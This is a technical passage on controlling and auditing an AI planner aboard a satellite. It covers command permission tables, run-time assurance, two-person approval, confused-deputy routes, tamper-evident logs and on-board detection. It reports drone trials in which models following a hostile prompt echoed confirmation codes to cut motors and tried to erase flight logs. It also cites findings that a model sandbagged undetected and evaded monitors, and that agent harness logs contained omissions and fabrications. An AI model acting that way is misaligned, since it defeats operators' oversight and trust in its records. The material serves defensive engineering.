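A fixed design would be easier to audit, because the engineer could read all the permitted connections from one file. But it would also require a new system image for each configuration change, and Furgala points out that low data rates make such images slow to send. On a satellite with Magnetite, somebody has to decide which capabilities each new application should get and update the inventory to match.

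The team compared Magnetite with a real-time version of Linux. In the 2022 measurements, switching between processes took an average of 498 processor cycles on Magnetite and 4,816 on Linux. The worst cases were 599 and 17,919 cycles, which is encouraging for flight software, where the worst case often matters most. Other operations were slower on Magnetite, such as acquiring a lock that no other thread was competing for, which took 6,301 cycles, against 217 on Linux. Whether a mission's applications run faster or slower will depend on how they use these functions.

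The port protects cFS from flaws in the operating system beneath it, but does not necessarily protect cFS applications from one another. The applications share an address space, and Furgala doesn't report splitting it up. If the planner and the attitude application both stay in that address space, the kernel can't isolate them from each other, so the example satellite would need to run the planner outside that space.

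In a project that ran from January 2025 to January 2026, SwRI built a prototype that applies zero trust, an approach in which a component gets no trust merely for being inside the system. The prototype divides a reference satellite's cFS software into three data flows: guidance and control, command and data handling, and payload operations. The divided software runs as separate real-time Linux images, each in its own virtual machine on seL4. SwRI reports that processor use fell. It also reports little added delay, because the timing between cFS applications affected delay more than the virtual machines did. Memory use rose because each image needs its own copy of Linux, and the number of threads also rose.

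SwRI gives no figures for any of these changes. It also aimed to authenticate and authorise every message, but it reports only on the divided software and its performance, with no results for authentication or for an attack from one segment on another. The design needs extra memory, and many NASA spacecraft would have too little RAM to run it. On spacecraft with enough memory, a planner in the payload segment could not overwrite the guidance software, but it could still interfere with other applications in its own segment.

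The third approach replaces cFS with Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software (CHSS), a new flight software platform from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and AFRL with functions modelled on those of cFS. CHSS runs on Magnetite, and its components are written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. AFRL says that CHSS applies zero trust and least privilege throughout. Skowyra, Mergendahl and Khazan, who helped develop the platform, report a successful evaluation against an existing US Space Force mission in *Holding the High Ground* (2023).

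Rewriting a mission's software all at once is expensive, so the engineering company DornerWorks is working on a gradual route, which it presented at the seL4 Summit (2026). A mission would first run all its old software inside one virtual machine on CHSS, then move applications out one at a time, keeping the system working at every step. Less critical software could stay in the virtual machine permanently. For the example satellite, moving the thruster and attitude applications out first would put a boundary between them and the planner early on, while moving only the camera application would leave the planner's dangerous connection to them in place.

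### Rules for individual commands

Isolation and capabilities control which components the planner can reach. They can't enforce a rule such as "point the camera, but never tilt more than 30 degrees", because a channel that allows pointing requests allows them at any angle. For rules like this, the enforcement point has to check the contents of each message.

Checking that a message is well formed does little to stop a component from exceeding its permissions. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a test of another protocol in which ordinary format validation rejected none of 138 attempts to do so, while a version that also declared permissions and allowed ranges rejected all of them.

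A useful rule takes five inputs: the sender $s$, the command $c$, its parameters $p$, the spacecraft's mode $m$ and the time $t$. With $R$ as the set of rules,

$$\text{allow}(s,c,p,m,t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one rule in } R \text{ permits this combination} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line makes refusal the default. SPARTA recommends the same for traffic between parts of a spacecraft, where the system should deny any flow the policy does not expressly permit. With this default, engineers don't have to think of every bad command in advance, because the planner can't use a command they forgot about.

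Here is a possible rule table for the example planner. The numbers are invented.

| Command from the planner | Permitted parameters | Mode | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point the camera | Tilt of up to 30° from straight down | Imaging | At least 5 minutes after the last pointing request |
| Capture an image | Up to 20 images per orbit | Imaging | While the target is in daylight |
| Add an entry to the on-board schedule | Only a pointing or image command that satisfies the rules above | Imaging | Release within the next 24 hours |

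There is no thruster row. Suppose that the planner sends four requests during one night, with the satellite in imaging mode throughout.

| Time | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:41 | Point at Perth, with a tilt of 12° | Allow | The request satisfies the pointing rule |
| 02:58 | Point at a target that needs a tilt of 48° | Refuse | The tilt exceeds 30° |
| 03:12 | Fire a thruster for two seconds | Refuse | No rule permits the planner to use this command |
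| 03:14 | Schedule the same firing for 04:30 | Refuse | The schedule rule accepts only pointing and image commands |

In safe mode, the enforcement point would have refused the Perth request as well. The mode can change after the planner schedules a command but before the scheduler releases it, so the scheduler should keep the planner's name on each entry and submit the command for a second check on release. Keeping the name would also prevent the ground's records from attributing the planner's scheduled commands to the operators.

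The enforcement point also has to take the time, the mode and the sender's identity from sources the planner can't alter. On an unmodified cFS satellite, the planner can change the clock, so it could set the time to fall within a permitted window.

The drone server blocks a command if the checking code itself fails. When telemetry is missing or out of date, it still accepts commands that bring the drone to a safer state, such as landing, but refuses commands that start new motion. Both rules are worth copying on spacecraft. For example, a spacecraft could refuse a new imaging manoeuvre when its attitude estimate is stale but still let fault management turn the solar panels towards the Sun. Refusing every command could leave the satellite without power before the next pass.

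Ramos Silva and Burke also found a gap in their own rules, which they have since closed. The command to cut the motors required confirmation, but one mode of the emergency-stop command cut them without it. Engineers should therefore group commands by their effect on the vehicle and compare the rules within each group. The team's code also contained five coordinate errors, each of which mixed up reference heights and turned "20 metres above home" into an instruction to fly underground. A limit on a spacecraft's tilt is equally unreliable unless the rule and the request measure the angle in the same way.

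These checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds per command, and writing each decision to the log took about one millisecond. Flight processors are often much slower than the computers that run drone servers, so a mission would have to measure the worst-case delay on its own hardware. A planner that sends a pointing request every few minutes can easily wait a few milliseconds, but a controller that adjusts wheel torque many times a second may not be able to.

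### Run-time assurance

Engineers often use run-time assurance for fast controllers. It monitors what a controller is about to do and steps in when the result would be unsafe. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between switching and filtering. A switching system hands control to a simpler backup controller or puts the satellite into safe mode. A filter lets the AI controller continue but changes its output as little as possible.

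Suppose that a satellite turns about one axis at rate $\omega$ and must stay below $\omega_{\max}$. Its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to turn, is $J$, so a torque $u$ changes the rate by $u/J$ per second. A common type of filter lets the rate approach its limit only gradually. It requires

$$\frac{u}{J} \le \gamma\,(\omega_{\max}-\omega)$$

where the constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the approach may happen. The filter then chooses the permitted torque closest to the one that the controller requested:

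$$u_{\text{safe}} = \min\left(u_{\text{requested}},\; J\gamma(\omega_{\max}-\omega)\right)$$

With $J = 0.1\ \text{kg m}^2$, $\gamma = 0.1$ per second and a limit of 2 degrees per second, a satellite turning at 1.5 degrees per second may receive at most 0.087 millinewton-metres of torque. The filter cuts a request for 1 millinewton-metre to that value. The permitted torque is zero at the limit, and above it the filter must apply a braking torque. When there are several constraints, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

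Filtering keeps the mission going, which is valuable when the spacecraft is out of contact with the ground. InnoCube's Safety Cage was a switching system, and an operator had to reset it after it tripped. If such a system tripped just after a pass, the experiment couldn't resume until at least the next one. But filters need a good model of the vehicle's motion and access to low-level commands such as torque. Hobbs and colleagues note that run-time assurance with access only to pointing targets tends to be more conservative and can't directly enforce limits on torque or turning speed. The example planner sends only pointing targets, so the limit on turning speed belongs in the attitude application.

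There is little public evidence of how well guardrails work on AI controllers in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight on a CubeSat that was probably the one AFRL announced in 2026. A neural network chose pointing directions and left control of the wheels to the satellite's attitude control system. It kept the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun, giving up its assigned pointing direction when the two goals conflicted. The network had been trained to do this, so it is little evidence of what a guardrail would have done. The team left reporting on the guardrail's performance to a later paper.

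Unlike a permission rule, run-time assurance protects limits on the vehicle's state, such as speed, temperature, fuel or distance from a forbidden zone. The 03:12 firing would probably break none of these limits, so a guardrail might let the command through, but the permission rule refuses it because of who sent it. A permitted pointing request would pass the rule table even if a damaged wheel made the turn unsafe, and the guardrail would then have to intervene.

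### Approval by two people

Automatic rules may not be good enough for a few commands. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in an action, so that neither can complete it alone. In SPARTA's version, the second person must independently review the specific action before approving it, though the two can work in different places. The rule covers access to any system that can command the spacecraft, including reprogramming of the flight software. A mission that narrows the rule must document what it left out and who accepted the risk. On the example satellite, the rule should also cover changes to the planner's rule table, since one new row could let the planner command the thrusters.

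Software confirmation is a poor substitute. The drone server answered critical commands with a warning and a code, and the model had to repeat the command with the code to confirm it. This stopped accidental commands and forged codes, but some models that followed the hostile prompt read the reply, sent back the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that confirmation has to arrive by a route the model can't use, and they leave that to future work. Adding a second AI component may not solve the problem either, because two copies of a model may make the same mistake.

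Human approval is slow when the satellite is out of contact. If the planner proposes a manoeuvre just after a pass over the example satellite's only ground station, the proposal takes at least 83 minutes to reach the ground. If the review then takes longer than the rest of that contact, operators have to send their answer an orbit later, about three hours after the request. The delay is longer when an orbit misses the station. These delays are tolerable for routine orbit changes but may be far too long for avoiding a collision.

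Operators can reduce the delay by approving a limited action in advance. Two people might permit one thruster firing of up to 10 centimetres per second between 05:00 and 05:20 to avoid a particular piece of debris. The enforcement point would treat this as a temporary rule and delete it after one use or at 05:20. Advance approval is somewhat less safe, because the two people judge the situation as it was during the pass. A narrow permission limits the harm that could result if the situation changes or the planner is faulty.

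Recovery actions should not have to wait for confirmation. The drone server never requires it for landing or returning to the launch point, and a satellite's fault management likewise needs to be able to enter safe mode without it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component that uses its own permissions to carry out a request for another component that lacks them. On the example satellite, the planner can't command the thrusters, but the attitude application can, because it uses them to slow the reaction wheels. If the attitude application also accepted a message such as "slow the wheels now" from the planner, the planner could cause a firing without commanding the thrusters directly. The thruster driver would receive a valid command from a permitted sender.

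Heiser argues that capabilities prevent this problem, while access-control lists leave systems open to it. With a list, the deputy acts on its own rights, regardless of who made the request. A capability system can require the requester to supply the capability for the resource it wants the deputy to use, and the planner has none for the thrusters. This works well for a file service but less well here, because the attitude application needs its own thruster capability to manage the wheels. The kernel cannot distinguish a firing that the planner provoked from one that the attitude application needed anyway.

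The simplest protection is to remove the "slow the wheels" message from the planner's permitted commands. Where one component must act for another, the message should identify the original requester, and the enforcement point should allow the action only if both the requester and the component acting for it have permission.

This still leaves the indirect route from the inventory, where a series of permitted pointing requests ends in a thruster firing. The enforcement point could refuse new pointing requests from the planner once the wheels reach, say, 80% of their speed limit, and the attitude application could slow the wheels at a time the operators have approved. Acting at this stage is safer than refusing the firing itself, which could make the satellite lose control of its attitude. The satellite misses some images, but the planner's requests can no longer determine when the thrusters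 fire.

People can also be confused deputies. An operator who approves the planner's proposed manoeuvre without checking it lets the planner use authority it does not have. A second operator's approval adds little protection if both operators rely on the planner's own summary, because neither has reviewed the action independently.

### What refused requests reveal

On the open bus, the 03:12 command looked like any other thruster command. An enforcement point would refuse it and record the sender, the command, the parameters, the mode, the time and the rule that applied. The thrusters would not fire, and operators could examine the request at the next pass. Since the planner has no reason to use the thrusters, even one such refusal deserves an investigation.

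Other refusals mean much less. A planner that asks for a tilt of 48 degrees may have misjudged the geometry, and a busy planner might do so every day. A change in the pattern of requests is more informative than any single request. In the example, the planner tried to fire a thruster and two minutes later tried to schedule the same firing. This suggests a search for another route, although a retry function in faulty code could produce the same two requests. In one of the drone trials, a model tried in a single turn to cut the motors, force the drone to arm, take off to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server refused all four commands. The attempt to erase the logs would interest an investigator even if the other three had an innocent explanation.

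Refusals also give the planner information. The drone server returns a reason and a suggested remedy with each refusal, which helps a model correct an honest mistake. One model used the reason and the command descriptions to work out the confirmation procedure without prompting. The example satellite could report to the planner that 48 degrees exceeds the tilt limit, which the planner needs to know to choose another target. For a thruster request, the satellite need only return "refused" and can send the full reason to the operators.

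A faulty planner could repeat a forbidden request thousands of times between passes and fill the satellite's storage with log entries. The enforcement point can log the first few requests in full and count the rest, as long as it records when the series began and ended. It should also slow the planner down rather than shut down the flight computer.

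## Keeping an audit log that the component cannot alter

An audit log is a protected, timestamped record of access requests and their outcomes. The enforcement point refused the planner's thruster request at 03:12 and logged it. Operators will read that entry hours later, so it has to contain the details they need, and they have to be able to check that nobody has changed it. Vanlyssel and colleagues, whose experiments exposed the weaknesses of the existing cFS logs, recommend recording the authenticated requester, the resource, the action and the outcome.

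A usable record also needs the command's parameters, to distinguish a two-second firing from a two-minute one. It needs the decision to allow or refuse the command, because a refused command and a failed one both leave the thruster idle. Finally, it needs a sequence number that rises by one with each record, to preserve the order of events and make gaps visible. The record below fits in 128 bytes, though its sizes and values are invented.

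| Field | Bytes | Record of the 03:12 request |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 8 | 41,203,377 |
| Time and state of the clock | 10 | 03:12:07.40; clock last corrected at 01:35 |
| Authenticated requester | 4 | AI planner |
| Original requester, if different | 4 | None |
| Resource | 2 | Thruster 2 |
| Action | 2 | Fire |
| Parameters | 28 | Duration of 2.0 seconds |
| Spacecraft mode | 1 | Imaging |
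| Decision and rule | 3 | Refused; no matching rule |
| Outcome | 2 | Command not forwarded |
| Digest of the AI record | 32 | Link to a longer record of how the planner reached this request |
| Authentication code | 32 | Value that the ground uses to check the record |

For an allowed command, the enforcement point should write the record before it forwards the command. If it waited for the outcome, a reset during a firing could leave no record of what had ordered the firing. Once the outcome is known, the enforcement point can add a second record containing the outcome and the first record's sequence number.

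### Why the component should not write its own record

If the planner logs its own requests, the log can be incomplete, although this design is simpler because the planner already has the details. A planner that crashes while sending a bad command may never reach the line of code that logs the command, and an intruder who controls the planner can leave the entry out.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent harness (the software that runs an AI agent) kept about itself. A hash chain, a common cryptographic method for detecting changes to existing log entries, detected none of them because the entries were false or missing from the start. A log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. Twenty-eight planted errors are too few to estimate a detection rate for real incidents, but the result is a good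 reason to keep the log outside the component.

The enforcement point is well placed to write the log because every request from the planner has to pass through it, and the channel identifies the sender. The log needs its own process and storage, and the planner should hold no capability for either.

A single log at the enforcement point still can't record a command that bypassed it. Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend recording at four boundaries: the framework, the scheduler, the communication service and the access to hardware. On the example satellite, the thruster driver could keep its own count of firings. If the enforcement point approved 12 firings in a day and the driver counted 13, one command bypassed the enforcement point.

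Such a count is particularly important when the mission wants to show that nothing went wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that one authenticated record of a forbidden action, together with a complete list of permissions, is enough to disprove the claim that an agent stayed within its authority. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation. An empty list of thruster requests from the planner is therefore weak evidence until the driver's count agrees with it.

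A second record is easy to get for commands sent from the ground. Bailey, Speelman and colleagues, writing for the Aerospace Corporation in 2019, recommend that the spacecraft and the ground log commands independently and compare the results. If telemetry is scarce, they can compare hashes of the command sequences instead. The planner's commands start on board, so the ground has no copy of its own, and the driver's log has to serve as the second record.

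### What to record about the AI component

The 128-byte record shows what the planner requested, but not what information it had or which model was running. A longer record for each decision can include both.

| Item | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model | Digest of the file of learned weights | Whether the approved model was running |
| Hash of the configuration | Digest of the settings and instructions | Whether someone had changed the settings |
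| Inputs | Battery charge, attitude estimate and cloud map, each with its time | Whether the planner used wrong or old data |
| Retrieved data | Target list and notes saved on earlier orbits | Whether saved data affected the decision |
| Tool calls | Requests to an orbit-prediction program, and its replies | Whether the error began in another program |
| Output | The complete plan, including requests not yet sent | What the planner would have done next |
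| Random seed | The number that starts the model's random choices | Whether the decision can be repeated |
| Human approval | Who approved which exact command, and what they saw | Whether the approval covered this action |

The program that loads the model should compute the model's hash, because a planner that has been tampered with could report the hash of the approved version. The software around the model can record inputs and tool calls as they pass through it. The log should also include the time of each input, because slow answers, like some in the ASTREA experiment, can be based on outdated data.

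Many models choose at random among several likely outputs, but engineers can try to repeat a decision on the ground by using the same random seed, inputs and software. A different result doesn't prove tampering, because different processors can round numbers differently, and small differences can grow over a long calculation.

Camera images are too large to copy into every record, so the record can instead hold an image's location and its digest, a short number computed from the whole file. An investigator can check the image against the digest to confirm that it is the one the planner received. But nobody can rebuild the image from its digest, so the satellite has to keep the file for as long as an investigator might need it.

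### Written reasoning as evidence

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The component under investigation produces this text, so an investigator cannot assume that it includes everything that mattered to the decision, even though it looks like an explanation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely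 than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. OpenAI still calls for auditing techniques that do not rely on the chain of thought alone. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would extend a technique used in Astra until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

None of this evidence concerns spacecraft, and a small on-board model might behave differently, but it suggests treating written reasoning as a lead. If the planner wrote that a lower orbit would bring more targets into view and then requested a thruster firing, the text would be good evidence that the request was not a coding error. The request could still have been deliberate if the text mentioned only clouds. The mission should store the reasoning with the rest of the output, but the reasoning can't replace the enforcement point's record. Many controllers, including the neural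 network on InnoCube, produce no written reasoning at all.

### A hash chain with four records

A hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A hash chain includes the previous digest in each new one:

$$h(i) = H\big(h(i-1)\,\|\,\text{record}(i)\big)$$

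The symbol $\|$ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. Each digest thus depends on every record so far.

In a toy version small enough to check by hand, a number $r(i)$ stands for each record, $h(0)=0$, and $h(i)$ is the remainder when $31\,h(i-1)+r(i)$ is divided by 997. The four records are the planner's requests from the night of the thruster command. An intruder later alters the third to hide the request, which changes its number from 312 to 317.

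| Record | Original $r(i)$ | Original $h(i)$ | $h(i)$ after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 02:41, point at Perth, allowed | 241 | 241 | 241 |
| 2. 02:58, tilt of 48°, refused | 258 | 750 | 750 |
| 3. 03:12, fire a thruster, refused | 312 | 631 | 636 |
| 4. 03:14, schedule the firing, refused | 314 | 932 | 90 |

If the intruder changes only the record, the check fails at record 3, where the stored digest is 631 and the recomputed one is 636. If the intruder also replaces 631 with 636, the check fails at record 4. Replacing both digests produces a chain with no internal error, but its final digest is now 90 instead of 932. If ground controllers received 932 during a pass at 04:45, they can tell that the log has been rewritten since then.

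The toy is useless as a real seal, because adding 997 to any record's number leaves the digest unchanged. SHA-256 gives an intruder no such easy way to alter a record and keep the same digest.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for AI agents that uses a chain of this kind with SHA-256. The system's check finds the first break and identifies it as a gap in the sequence numbers, a mismatch with the previous row or a change to the row itself. According to the paper, if a privileged user rewrites the whole table, the change can be detected only by comparison with a digest stored elsewhere. For a satellite, that digest would usually be stored on the ground. An intruder who took over the log service at 03:20 could rewrite the night's entries and recompute the chain before the 04:45 pass, and the ground would receive 90 as its first and only digest.

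### Keys that protect earlier entries

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, offer a way to protect records during such a gap. The log service has a secret key $a(i)$ for each record. It uses the key to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that nobody can produce without the key, and then replaces the key with its hash:

$$z(i) = \mathrm{MAC}_{a(i)}\big(h(i)\big), \qquad a(i+1) = H\big(a(i)\big)$$

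The service then destroys $a(i)$. The ground has the first key and can calculate all the others. An intruder who takes over after record 3 finds only $a(4)$ and can't reverse the hash to get $a(3)$, so they can write anything in record 4 but can't produce a valid code for an altered record 3. An intruder who arrives after the service has written a record but before it has destroyed the key can also alter that record.

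The ground can also detect deletions. If the intruder removes record 3 and moves record 4 into its place, the ground will check it with the wrong key, and the check will fail. If the intruder cuts off the end of the log, the closing entry that Schneier and Kelsey require will be missing. A satellite's log rarely closes, so the ground should also compare the last sequence number with the number of records it expects.

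The method works only if the service destroys every copy of its old keys, and spacecraft have many mechanisms that copy memory. If a backup computer or a saved state still holds the key from midnight, an intruder who finds it can forge every record made since midnight. Running the log service in its own process also keeps the planner from reading the current key.

If the service loses the current key in a reset, it can start a new log with a random key, encrypt that key so that only the ground can read it, and store the encrypted key in the first entry. Schneier and Kelsey let the designer decide whether the machine may keep logging while it waits for confirmation. A satellite has to keep logging because confirmation could take hours.

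Schneier and Kelsey also describe the method as a trade-off between how often a machine reports to a trusted one and how often its designers expect it to be compromised. A satellite's orbit limits contact with the ground, but a small tamper-resistant device on board could accept digests of the log every minute. Two ordinary computers could also record each other's latest digests, as Schneier and Kelsey suggest for groups of untrusted machines, so that an intruder would have to alter both logs.

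### Merkle trees for short proofs

To check one record against a later digest, a hash chain needs every record in between. At 50 records a second, that can mean millions of them. Kelsey and Schneier (1999), in *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs*, already worked on reducing the data exchange for slow links. A Merkle tree reduces it much further. The log service hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest, the root, is left. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* uses an example with four records, for which the root is

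$$R = H\Big(H\big(H(r_1)\,\|\,H(r_2)\big)\,\Big\|\,H\big(H(r_3)\,\|\,H(r_4)\big)\Big)$$

To show that record 3 is in the log, the satellite sends the record, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The ground computes the root from these, without needing the other three records, and compares it with the root it already holds. For $n$ records, the proof contains about $\log_2 n$ hashes, so doubling the number of records adds only one hash.

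In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach compare the two methods on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event is in the log could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain but takes 3 kilobytes with their tree. Their prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, 35 times the example satellite's rate, though a flight processor may be much slower.

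Their tree can also prove that a later root covers the same early records as an older one, which exposes a logger that rewrites the log from an earlier point. This protection depends on regular checks, so the ground software should check each new digest automatically and keep the old ones where the log's administrators can't replace them.

Hashes, codes and trees can't bring back a deleted record. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion takes hardware that can write but not erase. A second copy that the intruder can't reach also helps. These methods also can't expose a false entry that the log service accepted before sealing it. If a faulty sensor reports a closed thruster valve as open, the log will preserve the error. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey gave the same warning, that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine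 is honest when the logs are written".

### What to send, keep and discard

Suppose the example satellite writes 50 records a second, including routine commands to wheels and heaters. At 128 bytes each, a day's log takes

$$50 \times 128 \times 86{,}400 \approx 553\ \text{megabytes}$$

Six passes of 8 minutes at 1 megabit per second can carry

$$\frac{6 \times 480 \times 10^6}{8} = 360\ \text{megabytes}$$

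Those 360 megabytes also have to carry the images the mission exists to collect. Even without images, the satellite couldn't send its whole log. But one 32-byte digest a minute adds up to only 46 kilobytes a day, or about 0.01% of the downlink.

The satellite can build a Merkle tree for each minute's 3,000 records and chain the roots, so that the digest for minute $m$ is $d(m) = H(d(m-1)\,\|\,R(m))$. A proof for one record then needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. The ground also needs the previous value of the record chain, another 32 bytes, to check the authentication code. With these additions, sending a record takes 544 bytes.

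An intruder who takes over the log service can't forge the codes of earlier records, but can write new records with valid codes and later change them. Once the ground has the digest covering those new records, it can detect such changes too.

With digests on the ground, most records can stay on the satellite until someone asks for them. The quantities in the middle two rows of the table below are assumptions.

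| Data | Amount per day | Size per day | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digests | 1,440 | 46 kB | Send first at every pass |
| Planner requests, refusals, thruster commands, and changes to the mode, clock, software, keys or rules | 2,000 records | 1.1 MB with proofs | Send at the next pass |
| AI records, without images | 200 records of 20 kB | 4 MB | Send after the urgent records |
| Complete log | 4.3 million records | 553 MB | Keep on board and send parts on request |

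The first three rows add up to about 5.1 megabytes, or 1.4% of the downlink. If operators want everything from the ten minutes around the thruster request, the satellite has to send another 3.8 megabytes, which takes 31 seconds.

With 8 gigabytes of storage for the log, the satellite could keep two weeks of records. On a spacecraft with 8 megabytes of storage, the figure Landau gives for many NASA missions, the same log would fill that storage in 21 minutes, much less than an orbit. Such a mission would have to leave routine commands out of the log. The 2,000 urgent records alone take 256 kilobytes a day without their proofs.

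When storage runs low, the satellite should discard the oldest routine records first, and only those whose digests the ground has confirmed. It should keep the records around a refused thruster command until operators release them. *Guardians of the Galaxy* (Abbasi, Falco and colleagues), a report on a 2025 seminar of 40 space security specialists, proposes sending forensic records gradually over several passes, so the satellite also has to record which parts have arrived.

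The deletion method in *aiAuthZ* is useful for the larger AI records. After a set period, its log can erase the encrypted contents of a row while keeping the row and the digest of its contents. The log records each erasure in a separate entry, and the chain still passes its checks. Crosby and Wallach's tree goes further and can prove that a logger deleted only the events that an agreed rule allowed.

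The discard rule could help an intruder. If all components shared one storage area, a planner could push out older evidence by sending thousands of harmless requests. With separate quotas, the planner's records can displace only other records about the planner. The satellite can also protect records of the requests it refuses from deletion.

### Clock errors

A spacecraft clock that runs fast by ten parts per million gains 0.86 seconds a day. The example satellite's records are 20 milliseconds apart on average, so after about 33 minutes the drift can reverse the apparent order of two events from different computers. Sequence numbers avoid the problem within one log, but comparing logs from several spacecraft takes more work.

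Deliberate changes to the clock are more serious, and cFS lets any application make them. The log service should use a counter that no application can set, and record each clock correction with the old and new times.

The ground can also set limits on when a record was sealed. At each pass, it sends a fresh random number, which the log service adds to the chain. The number was not available on board earlier, so every record after it in the chain must have been sealed after it arrived. The digest that the ground receives at the next pass sets the latest possible time for the records it covers. If the random number arrived at 01:35 and the digest at 04:45, the log service sealed the thruster record between those times, whatever time the record gives. This interval of about three hours is wide, but an intruder can't widen it by changing the clock.

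### Radiation damage

Radiation can flip a bit in a stored record, and the record's integrity check then fails as it would after tampering. Abbasi and colleagues warn that operators may therefore blame an attack on a solar flare or a pass through a radiation belt. Engineers would expect a cluster of errors in a region of strong radiation, but an intruder can predict when the satellite will be there and could tamper with the log at that time.

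Ground operators can often correct small errors in a record without knowing the cause. A 128-byte record has 1,024 bits. If one has flipped, they can flip each bit in turn until the authentication code matches, which takes at most 1,024 attempts. Correcting two flipped bits takes at most 523,776 attempts, still little work for a ground computer. This also works if an intruder changed a bit to turn "refused" into "allowed". It fails if much of the record is missing.

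One damaged record could also make the checks fail for every record after it, because each digest depends on the one before. The log service can limit this by restarting the record chain from the latest digest every minute. The ground already has that digest, so it can resume checking at the start of the next minute.

An error in the current key is worse, because it makes every later code wrong. The service can keep three copies of the key, use the value that at least two share, and erase all three when the key changes. If an error still gets through, ground operators can try the 256 keys that differ from the expected one by a single bit. If one of them reproduces all the later codes, radiation is the likely cause.

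Automatic repair can remove evidence too. Error-correcting memory and redundant processors restore the right value without determining why it was wrong. Abbasi and colleagues want these corrections recorded and anomaly journals preserved across resets. For each repair, the log could include the time, the address, and the old and new values.

A fault may also make the spacecraft switch to its backup computer. Bailey and colleagues note that such a switch between passes can destroy the data needed to explain an anomaly. The log should therefore go to non-volatile storage that both computers can read. If the service saves routine records once a second, a sudden switch loses about 50 of them, so the service should save thruster commands and refusals immediately.

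## Detecting misuse on board

If the 03:12 thruster command had got through, operators would have found it in the audit log at the next pass, long after the firing. A detector on the satellite can check the same records as they arrive and raise an alarm within seconds.

The enforcement point already stops requests that break its rules, and its refusals are a useful signal. The detector looks for misuse that the enforcement point lets through or never receives. For example, the rule table may contain a mistake, a command may reach the thruster driver by another route, or a series of permitted pointing requests may end in a thruster firing.

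According to *Beyond Obscurity*, by Davis, Slay and Arachchilage, a 2025 policy of the US Committee on National Security Systems makes real-time on-board intrusion detection part of the minimum defence required for space systems that support national security.

### Valid commands without authority

Authentication establishes who sent a command, but not whether the command is safe or expected. *SpaceCOP*, a talk by Bailey and Tinney (2026) at the hacker conference DEF CON, lists commands that can pass every check of source, encryption and format and still do harm. Examples include a wheel torque beyond safe limits, a thruster command outside a manoeuvre window, an exit from safe mode at an unexpected time and an authorised command that disables a protection.

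A detector needs the time, the spacecraft's mode and the command's parameters as well as the command itself. Suppose operators have approved one two-second thruster firing between 05:00 and 05:20. A two-second firing at 05:10 is normal if the satellite is in the expected mode, but wrong if it has since entered safe mode. The same command at 03:12 is unauthorised because of its timing, and a two-minute firing at 05:10 has the wrong duration parameter.

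Ground monitoring can catch some misuse, but Bailey and Tinney point out that it fails when the satellite is out of contact, when the relevant data never reaches the downlink, or when the effect occurs faster than an operator can respond. Telemetry can also be false. In a NOS3 simulation in *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026), ground software accepted false but well-formed telemetry as genuine.

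Most satellites repeat much the same commands in every orbit, so unusual activity stands out more than it would on an office network. An AI planner weakens this advantage, because missions install planners to respond differently to different situations.

### From an indicator to an alert

Security teams often look for indicators of compromise, which are traces of known attacks, such as the hash of a malicious file. An indicator of behaviour is a pattern of activity that suggests misuse, such as a valid command sent outside its approved time window. If a planner exceeds its authority because of a defect or its own choice, there may be no malicious file to find, but indicators of behaviour can still reveal the misuse.

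The Aerospace Corporation lists 193 indicators of behaviour in its SPARTA catalogue. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the initial work. The team started from the top 50 attacks in the catalogue (Via Satellite, 2025). Each indicator has a description and a pattern in STIX, a standard language for exchanging information about cyber threats.

One of them concerns a burn (a thruster firing) outside the planned timeline. An engineer could turn it into a check on the example satellite as follows.

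| Step | Example satellite |
|---|---|
| Expected behaviour | The thrusters fire only in a window that operators have approved, or when the attitude application has to slow wheels that are close to their speed limit |
| Required data | Time, duration and requester of each firing; approved windows; spacecraft mode; wheel speeds |
| Rule | Raise an alarm if a firing falls outside every approved window while all wheels are below 80% of their speed limit |
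| Alert | Thruster 2 fired at 03:12:07 for 2.0 seconds in imaging mode; requester: AI planner; no approved window; fastest wheel at 41% of its limit |

The published pattern covers only part of this. It compares the time of the burn command with an "expected" time, but the mission has to supply that time, a tolerance and the exception for routine wheel management, which would otherwise set off the alarm. The alert should also give the sequence numbers of the log records around the firing, so operators know which to download.

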